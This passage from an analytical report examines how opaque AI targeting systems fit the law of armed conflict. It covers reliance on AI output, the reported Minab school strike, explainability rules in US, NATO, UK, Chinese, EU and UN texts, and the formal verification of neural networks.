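or 81 to 1, which is a 98.8 per cent chance that the site is military. But if the system merely read the database, its recommendation adds nothing. The odds stay at 9 to 1, a 90 per cent chance, and the site is about eight times as likely to be civilian as the analyst believes.

To judge proportionality, an analyst also needs to know what the building might be if it is not military, and a score of 90 per cent for "military" does not provide that. Attacking an empty warehouse by mistake would kill nobody, but a 10 per cent chance of killing all 150 people in a school gives an expected toll of 15. Lawyers do not reduce proportionality to a sum like this, and the presumption about schools might already rule out the attack. But an analyst who has only the score cannot begin to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

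The argument therefore supports a narrower duty than its conclusion suggests. People who rely on a system need to know how often it is right in conditions like the present ones, which sources it draws on, and which errors it cannot detect. They also need another way to check the target. They can meet these requirements without following the model's computation. No international court is known to have ruled on an attack in which the attacker relied on a learned system, so the exact extent of the duty is still debated.

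### Informants and other sources that commanders cannot inspect

Defenders of military AI can reply that the law judges whether the commander acted reasonably, and that commanders have always relied on intelligence they could not inspect. A general cannot observe an informant's thinking or repeat an analyst's work. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that both AI and people are only as good as the data they can draw on.

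Serious errors also happened long before learned systems. Georgia Tech (2026) cites Igloo White, an American sensor network that Vietnamese decoys often misled, and the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. American planners meant to bomb a Yugoslav supply agency but got its location wrong. The databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

The reply refutes the case for a general duty to explain how a system works inside. But intelligence staffs also evaluate what informants tell them. Many NATO forces grade each report with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. A reliable source can still report something that other evidence contradicts. Tests of an AI system can supply something like the letter grade. To assign the number, an analyst has to compare the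 output with independent evidence, and so must know what information the system has already used.

An officer can also ask an informant how he knows something, and will treat the report differently if the informant says he read it in last year's newspaper. So the comparison with human sources supports a duty to find out where a system's recommendation comes from, even though it undermines a duty to understand the calculation.

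### The ICRC's position and the call for explicability

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapon systems, the ICRC urged states to prohibit those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, mainly because such weapons would be indiscriminate. Because this test concerns a weapon's effects, a weapon that uses a neural network could pass if its users knew well enough what it would strike in a given place and time. The position covers only autonomous weapons, so it does not settle what an officer must know about software that proposes targets.

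The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty's article on weapon reviews, wants states to go further and make explicability a legal requirement for autonomy in weapons. Explicability concerns how intelligible a technology's inner workings are. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* borrows the principle from civilian rules on automated decisions. The requirement would prohibit some kinds of system outright and give weapon reviewers and courts a standard for judging the rest. By proposing a new requirement, the group implicitly concedes that existing law does not state one, though it may still think that existing law points that way.

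In the podcast *Predictability & understanding technology*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) propose that a user should be able to describe the external conditions that will trigger force, though they do not expect soldiers to read code. They therefore object to a weapon that has learned to recognise tanks if its user can only say that it attacks things that look like tanks. They also reject weapons that change their own target profiles after activation, because nobody could have described those profiles in advance.

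How much this would prohibit depends on how precise the description has to be. Engineers can discover many of a classifier's triggers by changing one feature of a picture at a time, and could give the user a list of them. If the list had to be complete, hardly any image classifier would qualify. The test is also not sufficient by itself, because an anti-personnel mine passes it easily. The group therefore adds other rules, including a ban on systems that target people.

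Article 36 points out that civilian rules also require a response to people harmed by automated processing. The law of war has no counterpart to this part of the civilian principle. A bank customer in Europe may be entitled to an explanation of an automated refusal, but the family of someone killed in an air strike has no comparable right to learn how the attacker selected the target.

### Legal review of new weapons

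Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty creates no outside inspector and does not oblige states to publish their reviews. The United States is not a party but has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s.

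Reviewers of a rifle can examine what its bullet does to a body and how accurately it fires. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon must also find out whether it can tell a tank from a bus where the army plans to use it. They can limit their approval to certain conditions, such as open sea. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that current proposals would extend autonomous targeting from air defence to ground combat and cities. Approval of a classifier for air defence would be poor evidence of how it would behave in a street.

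It is less clear whether the duty covers decision-support software, which applies no force. Software for choosing targets is arguably a method of warfare because it affects whom an army attacks. A government could answer that maps and spreadsheets also affect this, and nobody reviews them as weapons. The argument for review is stronger when officers normally act on the software's proposals, because its errors then become errors in attacks. Dorsey (2026) objects in *Testing the Limits* that debates about fully autonomous weapons distract from the decision-support tools that AI companies are helping to build now, which select, prioritise and validate targets.

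Frequent updates also make review difficult, because a review covers only the system examined and a new model may behave differently. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon requires its forces to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of release. In May 2026, it also raised the number of companies cleared to supply such models to its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in legal staff or evaluation capacity. If each company released three models a year, reviewers would have to assess 24, each within a month. They could approve small changes quickly, but would first need tests good enough to show that a change was small.

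### The strike on the school in Minab

The American air campaign that began in Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how these rules apply to AI that proposes targets. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The data company Palantir built the system, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. Multiple sources told Lyngaas that Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

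On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead differ, partly because some include only children:

- Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, gives 123 children.
- EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a UN fact-finding mission's figure of 157 deaths.
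- Military Times gives at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, and attributes this to UN and Iranian officials.
- Lyngaas attributes a figure of at least 168 children to Iranian state media.
- Small Wars Journal (2026) gives 175 people, mostly young girls.

The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. In March, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had produced the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. Later accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry agree. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst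 had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

AI's role in the strike is less certain. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials involved in the inquiry said heavy dependence on AI had contributed. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. EconoTimes, also citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target. If so, Maven may only have passed on the error in the database. Small Wars Journal describes Claude's involvement in this strike as speculation, and former officials quoted by Military Times blamed people and the old data they had fed into Maven.

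The official findings could settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not published them by 23 October 2026. Lawmakers had demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the inquiry had been almost complete for months and that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to expect no release before 3 November. The public therefore knows the inquiry's conclusions only from unnamed officials.

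On these accounts, the most important legal question is whether the planners did everything feasible to verify the target. The school had its own website, and satellite images showed a playground and separate entrances. An analyst could have recognised these signs without knowing anything about Maven's models. Some staff apparently thought that the system checked the age of its data. A sentence in a manual could have corrected that mistake, but a heatmap or a list of model weights would not have.

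Time pressure is a weak excuse for an attacker who chooses when to begin, though it might explain why nobody looked. Suppose a check against recent images takes 30 minutes. Checking a thousand targets would then take 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 42 people. Hindustan Times relays officials' statements that the order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that civilian-protection staff had been cut. Unlike a missile-defence crew facing an incoming missile, a government planning an offensive can often wait a day or hire more analysts.

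Just Security, an online journal on security law, mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated material. If an inquiry confirmed this, opacity would matter even less to the case, because the commanders would have gone ahead despite having a reason for doubt that they could understand.

The UN mission, whose findings are not binding, concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in a second strike. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The finding does not establish that an AI system caused the error.

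### What an investigator must reconstruct

Corn told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output. To answer, they have to reconstruct what people knew and could have found out. The table separates the questions that a black-box model makes difficult from those that good records can answer.

| Question | Records needed | Does the model's opacity prevent an answer? |
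|---|---|---|
| What did the approving officer see? | Saved screens and messages, with times | No |
| How old was the information on the site, and had anyone corrected it? | Dated entries from every database, connected or not | No |
| Which system proposed the site, and from what sources? | Inputs, model version, settings and output | No |
| Why did the model rank this site above others? | The same records, plus access to the weights | Often |
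| Could staff have checked further? | Orders, shift lists, training records and interviews | No |
| Had anyone tested the system for this use? | Test results and legal reviews | No |

Good records would therefore give investigators most of what they need. The model's ranking could still matter. If it consistently placed sites with old entries above sites with recent ones, for example, the fault would affect other strikes too. Investigators could discover this by rerunning the model with the dates changed, even if they could not trace the calculation.

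Lawyers write down the reasons for a strike partly so that others can examine them later, and automatically drafted legal justifications could mislead those reviewers. If a language model writes the text and an officer approves it in seconds, the file contains a fluent argument that may never have been anyone's reason for the attack. The time the officer spent on the text and any changes they made would be better evidence of the officer's own judgment.

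On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice listed accountability and the protection of civilians among the subjects, and five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but nobody from the Pentagon or the companies. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval is enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions. Hegseth had told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions". His statement is compatible with the witnesses' doubts, because a person can make the final decision without enough time or information to make a different one.

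Human Rights Watch, which sent one of the witnesses, has proposed stricter rules in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), which calls for a moratorium until states require all military AI systems to be explainable and traceable, and keep the systems' speed and scale within users' mental capacities. Judging by the published accounts of Minab, traceability and a slower pace would have helped more than an explainable model, because they would have given staff a chance to find the 2019 observations. A perfectly transparent model reading the same database would still have treated the school as part of a base.

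### Whether opacity leaves nobody responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame. In his view, it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can foresee or control, so neither the programmer nor the commander deserves blame for what a learning machine does if neither could have foreseen or controlled it. Punishing the machine would make no sense either. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) raises a related concern, that the speed and scale of systems that propose targets create significant new risks for accountability.

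The state remains responsible in either case. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States ratified, a state is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and may owe compensation if it violates the laws of war. A claimant can invoke this rule without explaining how the neural network works.

Individual criminal guilt is harder to establish, because it depends on what a person knew or intended. Additional Protocol I, for example, treats an indiscriminate attack as a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm. An officer who honestly believed a system's wrong output may lack that knowledge. The same problem existed before AI. After the Belgrade bombing, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor found that the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target, nor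 senior leaders for being given wrong information by another agency. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded others, and the United States paid compensation, but nobody stood trial.

Large organisations can thus spread responsibility thinly even without a black box. In the accounts of Minab, staff relied on the software to notice old data, the company denied that this was its job, and planners did not see the analyst's observations. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with "the human operator and the chain of command". This assigns responsibility clearly but does not give the operator the knowledge needed to exercise it. Minor and colleagues warn against this arrangement, in which a bureaucracy makes someone accountable who never understood the system well enough to be morally responsible.

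Sparrow's argument also overlooks earlier decisions. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will attack may well be able to foresee that it will be unpredictable, and can be blamed for using it near civilians. Officials who approved the weapon without adequate tests also made a choice, as did anyone who set a pace that left no time for checks. The law punishes such carelessness less readily than deliberate attacks, but armies can dismiss or discipline people for it.

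A gap in individual responsibility remains when everyone has acted reasonably. Suppose engineers tested a weapon well, reviewers approved it for open sea, a commander used it there, and it attacked a fishing boat because of a flaw nobody could have found. The state would still have to answer for the attack, but no individual would deserve punishment. Minor and colleagues compare such cases to a bomb that malfunctions, where investigators turn to the manufacturer. Engineers can usually find and replace the broken part in a faulty bomb, but they may find no such part in a learned model, and so cannot be sure they have fixed the flaw. But once the military knows about the attack, it can no longer claim that a similar one was unforeseeable.

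## What armed forces and states require in their rules

The treaties that govern attacks do not mention explanations, but since 2020 many governments and armed forces have adopted texts that call for systems that personnel "understand", or that are "explainable", "traceable" or "predictable". These words commit armed forces to little unless the text also specifies who must understand what, at what stage, and who checks that they do.

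A complete rule for the vehicle classifier might require that every operator be able to name the conditions in which it mislabels buses before deployment, and that an examiner from outside the unit test that knowledge. Few official texts are that specific.

### American rules before 2026

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One of them, "traceable", requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology" and of the methods for developing and operating it. It also calls for auditable data sources, design procedures and documents. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that proposed the principles, had wanted "technical experts" to have this understanding. The department changed the phrase to "relevant personnel", which may include commanders and operators but does not name them.

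The principle covers all of the department's AI, including software that proposes targets. Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023, is more exact but applies only to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its main demands on understanding and control are these:

- Trained operators must find the interface "readily understandable", and it must show them the system's status.
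- Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the weapon's technologies and data sources.
- Commanders and operators must learn what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.
- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.

Testers must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as guns that defend a ship against sudden attack under an operator's supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the approval requirement when there is an urgent military need.

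Even this directive does not clearly require anyone to explain individual outputs. An engineer could satisfy the requirement for explainable "technologies and data sources" by explaining how the developers trained a neural network and where they got the photographs, without knowing why the network labelled a particular lorry as military.

### NATO and Britain

NATO included a principle of "explainability and traceability" in its AI strategy of October 2021. AI applications are to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods and procedures, and either NATO or its members are to verify this. The principle does not specify who must be able to understand an application. In 2022 the alliance set up a review board to put its principles into practice, beginning with a certification standard. But member states own most of the weapons and decide for themselves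 what to field.

The British Ministry of Defence goes further in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. It implements five principles from 2022, one of which is that AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". The directive applies to office software as well as weapons. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and keep records throughout a system's life.

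The 2022 policy also explains what "appropriately" may involve. Depending on the job, a person might need to know a system's purpose, where it should not be used, and how it can fail. The ministry concedes that some machine learning systems are hard to explain fully, and accepts an audit of either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people accountable for the system. A team with a black box can therefore comply by testing its outputs. This standard is realistic for a neural network, but it lets the accountable people decide how much auditing is enough.

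### China's list of unacceptable weapons

In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" weapons, defined as those with all five of these features: they are lethal, they operate without human control from start to finish, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. Other autonomous weapons would be acceptable if they remained under human control and were secure, credible, reliable and manageable.

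The feature concerning learning is about whether a weapon is predictable, not whether its behavior can be explained. A weapon whose network stayed fixed after training would lack this feature, however opaque the network was. A weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, so one with an off switch would not count as unacceptable. The proposal would probably prohibit few, if any, weapons that an army would want.

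### A stricter standard for civilian systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It requires civilian systems that it classes as high-risk to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a city.

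The Act also requires the developer to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may become dangerous. The system must keep automatic logs, and the people who oversee it must be able to notice automation bias. Developers may assess most high-risk systems themselves, but once these duties apply, public authorities can demand the documents and impose fines. The maximum fine for a large company is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

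These duties would apply to a city that used the vehicle classifier as a safety component in managing traffic, but not to an army that used the same network to choose targets. The exclusion reflects the EU's division of powers, which leaves national security to each member state. It does not imply that soldiers need less information than traffic managers. The Act also does not require interpretable models. A deployer can interpret a score of 0.94 properly by knowing how often such scores are right, and good instructions could include that information.

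### The wording in the UN talks

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where every decision requires consensus. Its compromise draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits the use of such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states should also ensure that commanders and operators understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, by testing it in realistic simulations and training people. They should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during use, and provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".

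The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed these measures. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) described users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key component of meaningful human control. Functional understanding here is closer to knowing what a weapon will do than to following its calculations.

According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft report of July 2026 required the operation and functioning of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The earlier December draft used none of these four words. The ICRC urged states to keep the July passage because, together with the rule on effects, it would put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

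States disagreed about terms such as predictability and explainability when they met between 31 August and 4 September. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record, gives several of their positions. Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as a basis for human control and accountability. Peru wanted to keep predictability and reliability, and to mention the traceability and explainability of a weapon's effects. Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common sense, arguing that anyone responsible for using such a weapon must want them.

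Other delegations asked how much of each quality was enough. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates, among others, had raised questions about the standard, and it supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia proposed that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects lawful. This is better than a bare adjective because it gives a purpose to measure against, so one can at least ask whether a commander had the information needed for a particular decision.

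The British delegation pointed out that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. It wanted weapons' "performance, behaviour and outputs" to be explainable to the people who decide on their development and use. Taken literally, this is more demanding than Peru's request. An investigator may be able to explain an effect, such as a burning lorry, from the flight log and sensor data, but explaining the output requires finding out why the network labelled the lorry as military.

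Britain also proposed to drop "traceable" and keep only "explainable". It describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic of its decisions. Combining the two requirements could do harm, because a state that could not meet both might neglect traceability even where it could have achieved it. Engineers can record the model version, inputs and settings of any neural network, and an inspector can confirm that the records exist, but no one may be able to give a faithful explanation. Accounts of the Minab strike suggest that an investigator could answer most questions from such records.

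States also disagreed about testing. Mexico and Ukraine wanted tests to reproduce the real conditions of combat, and Australia wanted to restore the word "realistic" before "simulations". Britain preferred to require simulations only "when necessary", because developers may be able to establish a weapon's performance in other ways.

The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to another United Nations transcript, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states would instead ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limits *can* be understood. He had also added text to clarify the contested terms. Changing "are" to "can be" means the requirement applies to the weapon and its documents rather than to the crew. If an army issues a clear manual that nobody opens, the weapon can be understood even though its crew does not understand it. The Patriot crews of 2003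 were in a similar position, because the testers' findings never reached their training.

On 4 September Türkiye said it would accept the report only on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations and did not require states to share source code or training data, according to another United Nations transcript. The experts adopted the final report by consensus the same day, their chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Delegates could change the wording until the report was adopted, so the drafts and debate show what states were willing to discuss, but not necessarily the exact wording they agreed.

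### Two more years of talks on weapons, and advice on everything else

The experts' report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. The conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. It did not mandate the group to negotiate a binding treaty, but Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a treaty was still possible.

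The ICRC pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution, approved in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Khaama Press reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal talks on a treaty. The convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. States therefore have no agreed duty to make autonomous weapons explainable, and they can renegotiate the wording from the September debate until 2028.

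Any text the experts produce will probably exclude software that only advises. The December draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The chair recorded on 4 September that coverage depends on a weapon's capability, not its main purpose. A missile battery with an automatic mode might therefore be covered even if its crew never used that mode. A program that proposes a thousand targets but leaves the firing to people would not be covered, although its errors can kill just as many people.

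The Netherlands launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in 2023, and this group of independent experts published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. The report covers military AI as a whole, and its central recommendation is that armed forces build responsibility into a system from the first design decisions. This is sensible for opacity in particular, because engineers can hardly add an interpretable model or complete logs to a finished system. But the report is advisory and not legally binding.

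### What changed in the United States in 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that made speed the priority. He argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using models whose behaviour does not fully match what people want. The strategy set the 30-day target for adopting new commercial models and required contracts with AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use". It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, not statute.

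The strategy also affects limits set by suppliers. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon by insisting that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Straits Times article that carries a Bloomberg investigation. A company that agrees to any lawful use can no longer set such a condition.

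The same investigation revealed that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. According to the revised doctrine, a person currently initiates actions, but this is expected to change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

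When a person only monitors an attack, as with a Patriot battery in automatic mode, it goes ahead unless they notice a reason to stop it. People who monitor attacks therefore need to recognise errors faster than people who initiate them, and to know beforehand which errors to expect. The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not include them.

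It also proposes that AI compare target data from several platforms to corroborate them. That works only if the platforms have independent sources. Some targeting experts hope for simpler automation that checks each target against public sources such as Google Maps and alerts a person to anything odd. Such a check might have been enough for the school in Minab, which had its own website, and an officer could have acted on the alert without understanding a model.

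The Pentagon disputes that it is removing people from decisions. According to NDTV's fuller version of the report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Joint Staff said the doctrine resulted from a process lasting several years. The official's statements can be true of current practice even if the doctrine is preparation for a different one.

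In June President Donald Trump told the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum released that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. In July Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update because nobody can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definitions matter as much as the rules on transparency, since a narrower definition would exempt more weapons from senior review even if the rules on explanation stayed the same.

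The deadline passed no later than September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, so it is unknown whether the requirement for technologies that personnel can audit and explain remains. The department may have revised the directive without publishing it, given how it handled the targeting doctrine. A law of December 2023 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but the notice need not be public.

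The Pentagon has meanwhile set target dates for a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memorandum of 30 November on the command, which is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists concern career fields, powers to buy equipment and the choice of a commander. None concerns the review of autonomous weapons or what operators must know about them. One would not expect a one-page schedule to include such rules, so their absence is weak evidence about the department's intentions.

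### Requirements that a system could fail

The table compares the main texts on the four questions. It uses the 2023 directive for the United States and the December 2025 draft for the UN.

| Text | Who must understand | What they must understand | At what stage | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle | "Relevant personnel" | The technology, its development and its operation | Development and use | Not specified |
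| US Directive 3000.09 | Operators, commanders and "relevant personnel" | The interface, the weapon's limits, its technologies and data sources | Design, testing, fielding and training | Testers and senior officials |
| NATO principle | Nobody named | AI applications | Not specified | NATO or member states |
| UK JSP 936 and the policy behind it | "Relevant individuals" | The system and its outputs | The whole life of the system | Project teams and senior officers |
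| China's 2022 paper | Nobody named | Nothing, but learning must not exceed human expectations | During use | Not specified |
| UN draft | Commanders and operators | Capabilities, limits, likely effects and the interface | Before deployment and afterwards | Each state |
| EU AI Act (civilian only) | Deployers | The system's output | Before sale and during use | Mostly developers, then public authorities |

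A requirement is testable if two honest examiners assessing the same system would usually reach the same verdict. The American rule on time and area comes closest to meeting this standard. If a commander sets a weapon to search ten square kilometres of sea for 20 minutes, and in a trial it attacks a target after 25 minutes, it has failed. Examiners can establish this without interpreting the word "appropriate".

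The rule that trained operators must find an interface "readily understandable" is also testable once somebody sets a pass mark. An army could decide that at least 90 per cent of trained operators must be able to look at the screen and name the weapon's mode and its next action. If the true share were only 90 per cent, the probability that 29 randomly chosen operators would all answer correctly is

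$$0.9^{29}\approx 0.047$$

If all 29 operators tested succeed, the examiners can be 95 per cent confident that more than 90 per cent of operators would. To allow one wrong answer, they need to test 46 operators. They could finish either test in a few days. The directive sets no such figure, so each programme can choose an easier test.

Examiners could also turn the UN rule on anticipated effects into a test. Before each trial, an officer would write down what the weapon may attack, where and when, and the examiners would count the trials in which it attacked outside that forecast. If this never happened in 300 independent trials, the approximation given earlier would put the rate below about 1 per cent. The examiners would also have to limit how vague the forecast may be, because "a vehicle, somewhere in the district" would cover almost any attack. The test suits a black box because the officer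 can base the forecast on experience rather than knowledge of the network.

"Explainable" is much harder to test. A contractor could attach a heatmap to every output and claim to meet the requirement, even if the heatmap only traced the outlines of vehicles. A usable rule would need to specify a test of faithfulness, such as changing the highlighted part of the image and checking that the score changes as the explanation implies. None of the texts in the table specifies such a test. NATO's "appropriately understandable" is vaguer still, because it doesn't specify who must understand the system or for what task, and no actual system could clearly fail it.

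Compliance with record-keeping requirements can be only partly checked. An inspector can tell whether a British project has its risk assessment or whether a civilian developer has stated the accuracy of its product, and a missing document is a clear failure. But a complete file does not prove that anyone understood the system.

Vague wording can be reasonably defended. A maintenance forecast and a missile require very different levels of understanding, so a principle that covers both has to be general. The 30 countries that belonged to NATO in 2021 were unlikely to agree on a pass mark, and technical standards written then might already be out of date. On this view, principles set a direction, and contracts and test plans supply the detail, which is how the British directive is meant to work. This defence is good where the detail exists and outsiders can see it, but test plans for weapons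 are mostly secret, and a 30-day schedule for adopting new models leaves little time to write them.

Even a precise requirement has little effect if the people who check compliance also want the system in service. Aviation regulators are separate from the manufacturers whose aircraft they certify and can refuse a certificate. But under Directive 3000.09, the officials who review an autonomous weapon work for the department that wants to field it, and its deputy secretary can waive the review.

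## Proving and limiting behaviour without understanding the model

If a timer switches off a weapon's search after 20 minutes, an examiner can confirm that limit without knowing anything about the weapon's neural network. Engineers have several other ways to restrict what a black box does without explaining its reasons. Some of these methods come with a mathematical guarantee, while others only make mistakes rarer or less harmful. Even the guarantees depend on assumptions, such as that the altimeter works.

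### Proof over every input in a region

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. For a network $f$, a region $X$ of possible inputs and a property $P$, the claim to prove is

$$\text{for every } x\in X,\quad f(x)\text{ satisfies }P$$

A test covers only the inputs tried, whereas a proof covers every input in $X$. Verification software usually searches for a counterexample, an input in $X$ for which $P$ fails. The property holds if the software shows that none exists, and if it finds one, engineers can study that specific failure.

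A network with one input and two hidden units is small enough to verify by hand. Its units use a common rule called ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x-2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,3-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

Suppose engineers want to prove that $y$ is at least 1 whenever $x$ lies between 0 and 5. Each unit is either on or off, which gives four cases:

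- If $x$ is below 2, only $h_2$ is on, and $y=3-x$ is more than 1.
- If $x$ is between 2 and 3, both are on, and $y$ is exactly 1.
- If $x$ is above 3, only $h_1$ is on, and $y=x-2$ is more than 1.
- Both can be off only if $x$ is at most 2 and at least 3, which is impossible.

Checking four cases therefore proves the property for infinitely many inputs. But each extra unit doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ cases, a number with 91 digits.

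### The collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks that each had 300 ReLU units in six layers. The networks were a prototype for ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and developers were exploring whether 45 small networks, together under three megabytes, could replace it. Each network's five inputs were the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The network scored five possible pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gave the one with the lowest score.

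One property concerned an intruder directly ahead. If $X_{\text{ahead}}$ is the set of such encounters, within stated ranges of distance and speed, and $s_a(x)$ is the score for advice $a$, the network must never advise "clear of conflict":

$$x\in X_{\text{ahead}}\ \Rightarrow\ s_{\text{clear}}(x)>\min_a s_a(x)$$

Reluplex avoids working through all $2^{300}$ cases. It starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule at some units, and repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only if repeated repairs fail. Most units never needed splitting. The table gives some of the results.

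| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar encounters: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" (two versions) | 42 for each | All proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
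| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

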